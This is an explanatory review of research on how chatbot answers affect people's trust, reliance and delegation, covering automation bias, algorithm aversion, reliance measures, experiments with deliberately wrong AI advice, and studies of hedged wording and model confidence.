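# How chatbot answers affect what people trust, rely on and delegate

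## What are trust, reliance and delegation, and how are they measured?

Chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots today run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to generate text. A person using a chatbot decides what to ask, whether to believe the answer, whether to check it, and which tasks to hand over to it next time. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how features of the answers, such as confident wording, cited sources, a friendly tone or a visible mistake, affect those decisions.

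The study of trust, reliance and delegation predates chatbots. It grew out of research on autopilots, factory controllers and medical alert systems, which supplied most of its vocabulary. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Engineers called the first failure misuse and the second disuse. The usual terms now are overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and only then.

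### Trust, reliance and delegation

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For a chatbot, trust is the user's belief that the system will perform well when she cannot be sure it will. Reliance is the observable act of adopting the answer or acting on it. Lee and See placed trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Many factors can intervene between trust and reliance, such as workload, shortage of time or confidence in one's own ability.

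People can rely on a chatbot's answer without trusting it, and they can trust a chatbot without relying on its answer. A traveller with three minutes to catch a train might follow a chatbot's answer about which platform to use, even though he suspects its timetable is out of date, because there is nobody to ask. The next day he might trust the chatbot more because it was right, but still follow the departure board when it shows a different platform. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar case of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it looks like the best option available. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

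Delegation means handing a task or decision to the system and letting its output stand. If the traveller asks for three routes, compares them and picks one, he has consulted the chatbot, but if he asks it to plan the journey and simply follows the plan, he has delegated. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish delegation from consultation by whether the person transfers decision authority to the AI. In their experiment with three different tasks, they recorded delegation as a yes-or-no choice between accepting the AI's output and acting alone.

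Recording whether someone accepts an answer gives a clear measure, but it doesn't distinguish a person who studies the answer for ten minutes first from one who accepts it at a glance. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation more strictly, as taking an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced thought. There is still little evidence that delegation in this sense is widespread. They point out that most studies of people who take health, legal or money questions to chatbots record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe what people then did.

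### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two older findings about reliance seem to contradict each other. The first is automation bias, the tendency to treat an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this definition from Mosier and colleagues. The term covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

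Both kinds occurred in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a test of software that warns prescribers about unsafe drug orders. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it worked correctly, but errors rose by 86.6% when it failed. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software at all.

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,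 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers scripted the suggestions, these figures show how doctors respond to supposed AI advice with a high error rate, not how often they would make mistakes in a real clinic.

People can also be reluctant to rely on algorithms, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither, with feedback on every forecast. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that was close to the student's actual performance.

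Human forecasts in this task had 15–29% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Mean confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

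*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people can give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person, so aversion to algorithms is not a general dislike of machines. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

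Differences in whether people could see errors may help reconcile these findings. The forecasters in the aversion studies received the true result after every forecast, so they could see each error. A doctor who follows a false alert isn't told that it is false when making the decision. Most chatbot users are probably closer to the doctor's position, since nobody tells them whether an answer is correct. However, this is an inference from the study designs, and all of these experiments used forecasting models, alerts or scripted suggestions rather than conversation.

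### What the common measures capture

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, in which participants rate statements about the system, or their confidence in it, on a numbered scale. To measure calibration, the match between a person's confidence and how often the answers are correct, researchers also need the system's actual accuracy. Ratings also don't reliably predict behaviour. In the aversion studies, participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but still bet on the human most of the time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate, partly because people may give high marks to a system that merely agrees with them. The same caution applies to questions about future behaviour. *Neither Replacement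 nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks.

The simplest behavioural measure of reliance is agreement, the share of a user's final answers that match the AI's. But a user can agree with the AI without relying on it, for example if she already knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia before the chatbot said so. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks a user into a mistake and one that makes the same mistake she had already made.

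Measuring whether people switch answers helps separate reliance on the AI from coincidental agreement. The user answers first, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. This design has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. But Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include one. Chatbot users in particular often ask because they have no answer yet. The switch fraction also counts a change from a right answer to a wrong one the same as a change from wrong to right.

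For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

Suppose a user guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the AI says 60,000, and she settles on 55,000. She moved 15,000 of the 20,000 between her guess and the AI's figure, so her weight of advice is 15,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when her first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Her score would be 0.75 whether the town has 60,000 inhabitants or 30,000, so the measure shows how much the advice influenced her but not whether it improved her estimate.

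Willingness to pay measures how much money a person would give up to get the advice. The bonus choice in Dietvorst and colleagues is similar because it tied money to the decision. In their first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38, so a typical person who turned the model down gave up about 40 cents. People can lose money by answering carelessly in such tests, but not in a questionnaire. Still, someone may pay for speed or convenience while doubting the content, and a high price is not evidence that the advice is correct.

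The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that she rejects. Both require an answer key. Schemmer and colleagues refine these measures by counting only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. They measure how often she switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often she keeps a right answer despite incorrect advice. This separates judgement from coincidental agreement better than the plain rates do, but it again requires asking the user for a first answer.

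### Why less overreliance can mean worse decisions

The rates also leave out how often the AI is wrong, which affects how much each kind of mistake lowers the user's score. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. She rejects the other 4 right answers and gets those questions wrong. She also rejects the other 6 wrong answers and gets 3 of those questions right. Her overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, which looks far worse than her underreliance of 4 out of 80, or 5%. Yet she scores 76 + 3 = 79, one fewer than if she had always followed the AI, because she lost four points by rejecting right answers and gained only three by rejecting wrong ones.

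If the AI is instead right 95% of the time, it again gives 20 wrong answers, now over 400 questions. The table shows the same user, first with the same habits and then after a warning has made her more wary.

| | AI right 80% | AI right 95%, same habits | AI right 95%, warier user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 76 of 80 | 361 of 380 | 342 of 380 |
| Wrong answers followed | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
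| Errors she repairs | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Her score | 79% | 91% | 87% |
| Score from always following | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The warning reduced overreliance from 70% to 40%, but her decisions got worse because she corrected only three more errors while rejecting 19 more right answers. Even if she spotted all 20 errors, she would correct only ten, so rejecting more than ten of the 380 right answers, or 2.6%, would leave her worse off than accepting every answer. With the weaker AI, the limit is higher, at 12.5%.

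Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general case for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. To be more accurate than the AI, a person must follow a share of its recommendations greater than twice its accuracy minus 100%. That threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Passing the threshold makes an improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. With a 70% accurate AI, someone who follows seven recommendations in ten may be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which seven she follows. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, her expected score is 58%.

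How often people rely on an AI is separate from how well they choose when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses from each. It compares the real user with an imaginary one who relies on the AI equally often but chooses the best occasions for it. The gap between the two is the loss from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the imaginary user and a fully rational one is the loss from relying too much or too little overall.

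Blindly following an AI is wise only in some cases. Schemmer and colleagues note that it is the best policy when the AI is better than the person on average and its errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect. If the errors follow a pattern, a user who learns it can do better than either she or the AI would alone. The scores above also weight all mistakes equally. If one of the 20 wrong answers concerns a drug dose, catching it may be worth losing many points elsewhere.

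### Questions without a right answer

People ask chatbots many questions whose answers nobody can sort into right and wrong, such as whether to leave a job or whether they were unfair to a sister. Researchers cannot calculate overreliance and underreliance rates for such questions. Agreement is also hard to count, because a chatbot may argue for both options or recommend nothing. A user may also accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask whether she has then relied on it.

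They propose measuring whether the user achieved her goal and how her well-being was afterwards. For personal advice, the follow-up may have to come days or weeks later. They define overreliance as relying on the LLM and not getting the desired outcome, and underreliance as missing an outcome that only relying on it would have brought. This gives researchers something to measure, but luck also affects outcomes. A person can take sensible advice to change jobs and join a firm that collapses a month later. No one can observe what would have happened had she decided otherwise. Randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for a decision and others not to would solve this for group averages, though not for any one person.

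Researchers can also observe how people use a chatbot's answer, without having to judge whether the answer is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and how much of the chatbot's text they keep in their final version. These records come close to measuring the conditions that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno set for delegation, since they can show whether someone checked the advice or looked at an alternative before acting on it.

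## What happens to people's own judgement when an AI answer is available?

In two sets of experiments from 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions with or without access to AI answers, and compared how well they did. Many of the AI answers were deliberately wrong. One set of experiments used short reasoning problems. The other used questions about films and let people say they didn't know.

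### Wrong advice displaces right answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an unrelated study that uses the same kind of test, includes a typical problem. The tall members of an athletics team have won three times as many medals as the short members, and the team has won 60 in total. How many did the short members win? The tempting answer is 20, a third of 60, but then the tall members would have won 60 and the team 80. The right answer is 15, with the tall members winning the other 45. Catching the mistake takes brief arithmetic and no special knowledge.

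In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven problems of this kind in a laboratory. One group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 people could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as often as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Participants then typed in whatever answer they wanted.

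People without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Those averages include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported the last figure as people accepting wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but it covers only the problems on which they chose to ask the AI. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of all problems for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems.

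Even the 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems. If it affected only people who opened the chat, accuracy fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or roughly 27 points, on the problems where they did so. So out of every 100 times that people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, and in about 27 of those they would otherwise have been right. In most of the other 53, they would probably have been wrong anyway. They would have got at most about 47 of the 100 right alone, so they still lost more than half of their right answers to the wrong advice.

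The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per problem. On a single problem without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when its advice was correct, much better than people with neither AI nor a time limit, but only 12.1% right when its advice was wrong.

Across the experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the AI was wrong. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so their experience with the chatbot may also have shaped their trust.

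### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who can't answer a question may also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers picked details that people seldom describe online so that their chatbot, which ran on a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the later experiments, they saw one of three recorded answers from the model for each question.

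In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, advice on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, advice on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
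| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice always displayed | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice always displayed | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, "I don't know" answers almost disappeared when people had access to AI advice. Participants also got fewer questions right. The researchers counted one of the three recorded AI answers as acceptable for two of the six questions and none for the other four, so someone who always copied the AI would have scored about 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored about the same, between 7% and 11%.

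In experiments 2 to 4, unpaid participants without AI averaged about 28 right answers, 28 "I don't know" responses and 45 wrong answers per 100 questions. With AI, they averaged 9 right answers, one "I don't know" and 89 wrong answers. So roughly 26 of the 45 extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and 18 replaced a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

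The advice had about the same effect whether people requested it or merely saw it. Without payment, "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points in experiment 3, where people had to ask for the advice, and by 33 points in experiment 4, where it appeared beside every question. With payment, they fell by 33 and 32 points respectively. These were separate experiments, and unpaid participants in experiment 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so nearly everyone saw it in both. Still, experiment 4 shows that an AI's answer can affect people who didn't choose to consult it. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, where people usually see them without having asked.

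### Confidence rises more than accuracy

In experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI gave a mean rating of 29.6 and got 28% right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, they gave a mean rating of 75.9 and got 10% right.

The reasoning problems produced a milder version of the same effect. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, mean confidence was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. Part of that rise was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone. But overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, still grew from about 20 points without AI to about 26 with it.

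People's confidence in their answers was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was wrong. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave had people rate their confidence on every problem and found no significant difference between problems with right and wrong advice. A rating ten points higher did go with 22% better odds that the answer was correct. But someone who double-checked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many of the chatbot's errors.

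### What payment and feedback change

The third experiment also tested whether payment and feedback would help people resist wrong advice. About half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each problem they answered correctly, and learned immediately after each problem whether they were right. When they asked for advice and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

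With payment and feedback, people's accuracy when given wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, and their accuracy on one problem without AI rose even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice thus lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. The difference between those two drops is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful, although they did make people reason better in general.

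Marcoccia and colleagues used payment without feedback, which had less effect. Under their rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. They predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by at most nine points without AI and six points with it. Payment also made people ask for advice less often. In experiment 3, they asked on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with payment and 5.27 without it. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven points.

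Most people with AI still answered when they should have declined. At the rates in experiment 4, the average paid participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and one without AI about 4 cents.

The contrast between the two papers suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although the tasks also differ, since people can't work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they went on to accept the advice of a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted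 38% from the helpful adviser and 48% from the wrong one, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

### Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a specific mental task to an outside aid, such as a sum to a calculator or a route to a satnav. Shaw and Nave introduced the term cognitive surrender for something they consider deeper, in which a person adopts the AI's judgement as her own with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave as saying that with a calculator "human reasoning stays in charge". He argues that in surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person doesn't notice that she has handed it over.

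The definitions therefore concern what happens in the person's mind, but Shaw and Nave classified cases by the person's final answer. They looked at problems where someone had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. They counted adopting that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem as offloading. Surrender made up 73.2% of cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

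This scoring fits the definitions poorly. Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers 20 to the medal problem. One person copies the number without checking it. Another tries to check it, makes a mistake and concludes that 20 is right. A third had already arrived at 20 herself and wanted confirmation. All three count as surrender, though only the first fits the definition. A fourth person solves the problem alone, sees the chatbot's 20 and keeps her own answer of 15. She counts as offloading, although she delegated nothing to the chatbot. The measure would also misclassify the standard example of offloading, which is using a calculator. Most people who type in a long sum copy the result without checking it, and would do the same if someone had tampered with the calculator, so they would count as surrendering. The measure can't be used when the advice is right, because careful and careless users then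 give the same answer.

The effect of payment and feedback is better evidence of low scrutiny. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally able, yet the group given payment and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often. Presumably, many people in the other group could have caught the errors but didn't. However, the feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, so they may simply have lowered their opinion of it. Shaw and Nave suggested this test: if people defer because they believe the AI is accurate, feedback should make them defer less. Deference did fall, from 80% of the wrong answers to about 58%. The remaining deference could be surrender or slow learning. Each person had only six problems with AI, about three of them with wrong advice, and many people didn't open the chat for all of them.

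The data therefore support the claim that people often follow wrong answers they could have caught, but they don't yet show that surrender is a separate mental process from offloading. To show that, researchers would need to record whether and how people checked the AI's answer, for example how long they spent on it, whether they tried to work the problem out, and how well they could justify what they submitted. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications.

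### Is it a mistake to follow the AI?

Following a source that is usually right can be the best policy even though it is sometimes wrong, as the earlier example of the 95% accurate AI showed. If researchers swapped road signs, a driver who trusts them would take the wrong turning. This would prove that she relies on signs, but not that signs normally make her journeys worse. The same limit applies to experiments with chatbots that researchers have rigged to be wrong half the time or nearly always.

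Shaw and Nave's own results support the objection. In their first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way however accurate the chatbot was, having one would help them on average whenever it was right more than 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3)). With a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, their accuracy would average about 67%. Even with one that was wrong on half of the problems, people did about five points better than people without one. The threshold is higher for people who do well alone. It was about 53% for the group with payment and feedback, although this estimate rests on one problem per person without AI.

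Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is statistically better than the person. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it". He emphasizes the cases where it is wrong, because people then do worse than they would have without it and feel surer of themselves. Wharton Executive Education quotes him as saying that a good system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong.

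No source can fully meet that demanding standard if people sometimes follow it without checking. The standard is more reasonable for the reasoning problems than for most questions, because a few seconds of arithmetic will expose the wrong answer. People could have done that check and still kept nearly all of the benefit.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that because their AI was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is less convincing, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions this model got wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Participants could reasonably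 expect a chatbot to know the colour of a film team's uniform. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If it were, people would often do better to answer than to say "I don't know".

The experiments show that a wrong answer from an AI can make people do worse than they would have done alone, partly because some people give that answer when they would otherwise have answered correctly or said they didn't know. The researchers assigned access to AI at random, so the effect is causal and doesn't just reflect differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't. The harm in ordinary life depends on how often chatbots are wrong and how often people check them, which neither paper measured.

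People may learn less when the AI gives them the right answer, which studies using rigged advice also can't show. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, where students could not use AI, their odds of getting word problems right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%).

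Rismanchian and colleagues inferred that students were using chatbots from the pattern of results, without observing it directly. Part of that pattern was that students did not speed up on word problems under supervision. They also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, which is consistent with this inference. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice and 17% lower in a later exam without it.

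## Do people rely less on an answer that admits doubt?

People often follow wrong answers that they could have caught, so a chatbot might help them by signalling which of its answers are doubtful. It can open with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or the interface can show a confidence score or colour the doubtful words. In several experiments, such signals made people more cautious. Whether this improved their decisions depended on how often the signals appeared on wrong answers and whether people could look for a better answer.

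### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedges with 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others used a fictional search tool, whose answers the researchers had adapted from real Copilot responses. Four of its eight answers were wrong. Everyone could search the web, and people with the tool could also click the links in its answers.

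One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, regardless of whether the answers were right.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%, and mean confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. People's own accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, all three measures moved in the same direction but by less (to 77.6%, 3.80 and 67.9%), and none of these three changes was significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a direct comparison of the two wordings showed no significant difference on any of the three measures.

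An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often people followed each kind, and how often people without AI reached the same answer on their own.

| | AI's right answers | AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
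| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only how people treated the answers that contained them. People who saw first-person hedges were also warier of wrong answers that had no hedge. Perhaps they took "I'm not sure" as information about the system, while the other group took "it's not clear" as information about the question. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

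Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. People followed 48.0% of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge, about 13 points more than the rate at which people without AI gave the same wrong answers. When the answers had no hedge, the difference was about 32 points.

Both kinds of hedge also led people to reject some right answers. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. At those rates, first-person hedges improve accuracy only if more than 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4)). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are rough because each has a large margin of error. But they suggest that if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, hedging at random will make its users less accurate, so its hedges need to appear mainly on wrong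 answers.

### What the model's confidence reveals and what users see

A language model carries some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. It generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and researchers can turn these probabilities into a measure of confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they treat the probability of each letter, A, B, C or D, as the model's confidence in that answer, such as 46% for C. For a question with a short written answer, they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these numbers.

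*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence in an answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading it. The study used exam questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions with GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

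The researchers compared the two using the calibration gap, which is the difference between the user's calibration error and the model's. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers, and 44 of those (88%) are right. It is 50% confident in the other 50, and 26 of those (52%) are right. Its confidence is two points away from its accuracy in both halves, so its calibration error is two points. A user reads the fluent explanations and rates every answer 85% likely to be right. Only 70 are right, so her calibration error is 15 points and the calibration gap is 13 points.

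She could remove her calibration error by rating every answer at 70%, but she still wouldn't know which 30 were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, discrimination is about 71% for the model's confidence and 50% for the user's ratings, the level expected by chance. The discrimination gap is 21 points.

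The table gives the real results. The last column covers answers whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's confidence | Users, ordinary wording | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination (50% is chance) | | | |
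| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

On the exam questions, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. On trivia, the gap was only about two points for GPT-4o mini, partly because the model's own confidence was too low. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 14 to 19 points. Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time, less often than on the full question sets.

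To test whether better wording would help, the researchers showed another 179 people explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's confidence. People gave higher ratings when the wording was more confident. The researchers then simulated a chatbot that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, and of "sure" explanations when it was above 75%.

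Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure the improvement, so the figures probably overstate it. With GPT-3.5, though, matched wording still did better than ordinary wording when averaged across all the cut-offs they tried. Its average calibration error was 20.3 points and its average discrimination was 64.9%.

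Matched wording helped people judge the AI's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. On the exam questions, people also had to choose an answer after seeing the AI's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

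Participants in the medical experiment could look things up, which may explain why hedges helped them. They reported using their own web search for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of answers without one in the same group.

### Longer answers inspire more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People rated answers with long explanations as most likely to be correct, followed by answers with short explanations, then those with none.

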